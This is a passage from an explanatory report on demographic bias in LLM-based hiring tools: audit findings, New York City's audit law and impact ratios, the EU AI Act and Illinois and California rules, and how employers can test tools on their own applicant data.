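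*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. Only one model favoured white names, and it also favoured men, while models that favoured Black names tended to favour women. The reversal fits Törnberg's suggestion that developers have overcorrected for bias based on names.

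Many recent audits have also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado found this preference in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions. But the paper discusses a contrasting result too, and suggests that the wording of the task and the job advertisement may determine which gender a model favors. The favored gender can also change between two questions about the same person. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less.

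Realistic details in a prompt can reveal bias that a bare prompt does not. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic context to hiring prompts and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Direct comparison can have a similar effect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found stronger prejudice when a model saw tweets in both dialects together than when it judged each separately.

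An employer should therefore not assume that its system is biased against the groups that human recruiters have usually disadvantaged. A preference for women or Black applicants also discriminates against individuals. An employer also cannot rely on another company's audit of the same model if the two companies use different prompts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of an audit's design can be about as large as the demographic bias it is meant to measure.

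### What checks does the law require?

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For each group, the auditor calculates

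$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or religion.

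For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with averages 0.1 standard deviations apart. About 48% of one group and 52% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer only interviews people above a cut-off that 1% of the lower-scoring group reaches, 1.3% of the other group reaches it, and the ratio falls to 0.77. A 0.1 standard deviation difference in averages would have been at the limit of what Abdullah X counted as practically equivalent.

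This kind of audit has one advantage over WinoBias because it measures the output of the whole tool. Its results include the effect of any names the software missed, although the audit can't identify those names as the cause.

Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and outsiders can't easily check. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

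#### The European Union and other US states

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates. From December 2027, developers of such software will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test the system, and monitor it after release, and employers who use it will have to monitor how it works. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups.

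The Act exempts some tools that only do a narrow preparatory task, as a name recogniser might. The company that builds Charlotte's profile probably could not use this exemption, because it does not apply to a hiring system that profiles people.

Illinois and California focus more on the outcome. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. The state does not require a bias audit. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions. They don't require testing either, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

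A WinoBias or GAP score alone would not satisfy any of these laws. Even a good score would be weak evidence in California, because it doesn't show how the employer's own applicants fared.

### Checking on the deployer's own data

The best evidence about a hiring tool comes from the documents and decisions it will handle. The recruitment company in the example could take a random sample of its own letters, mark the names and pronoun links by hand, and count the tool's errors for each group. It could then correct the errors, run the ranking program again, and count how many applicants move across the cut-off, which would directly measure how often the errors lead to harm.

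The company could also change the names in real CVs and run the whole product again. This requires no information about the applicants' race or religion. To avoid the blind spot Törnberg describes, it should vary the dialect too, and have speakers of each dialect check that the new versions sound natural.

Comparing real outcomes is harder, because companies often don't know which groups their applicants belong to. Applicants can volunteer the information, but those who decline may differ from those who answer. Names are a weak guide to race. European privacy law also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, although the AI Act allows developers, under strict safeguards, to use such data to find and correct bias.

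Outcomes can also mislead, because an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. It never finds out whether the tool was wrong to reject someone. It could have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores, though recruiters have biases too.

A small employer may process too few applications to detect anything but a very large gap, and few small employers can afford to pay people to label thousands of names. The software's supplier can more easily combine data from many customers, but it has a reason to prefer a reassuring result. An independent auditor with access to the combined data would help with both problems.

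A check before release also goes out of date. Talat and Blodgett point out that language changes and people find new uses for a system, so a fixed test suits a particular task at a particular time. The software changes too. An update can make a name recogniser worse, as happened with spaCy, and an employer that replaced an old chatbot with a new one could find that the chatbot's racial bias had changed direction.

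Running the same set of CVs before each update would catch many such changes with little effort. Some suppliers update models without telling their customers, so the employer would also need to repeat the test on a schedule. New York's yearly audit is too infrequent for this, since a supplier could replace the model the day after the audit.
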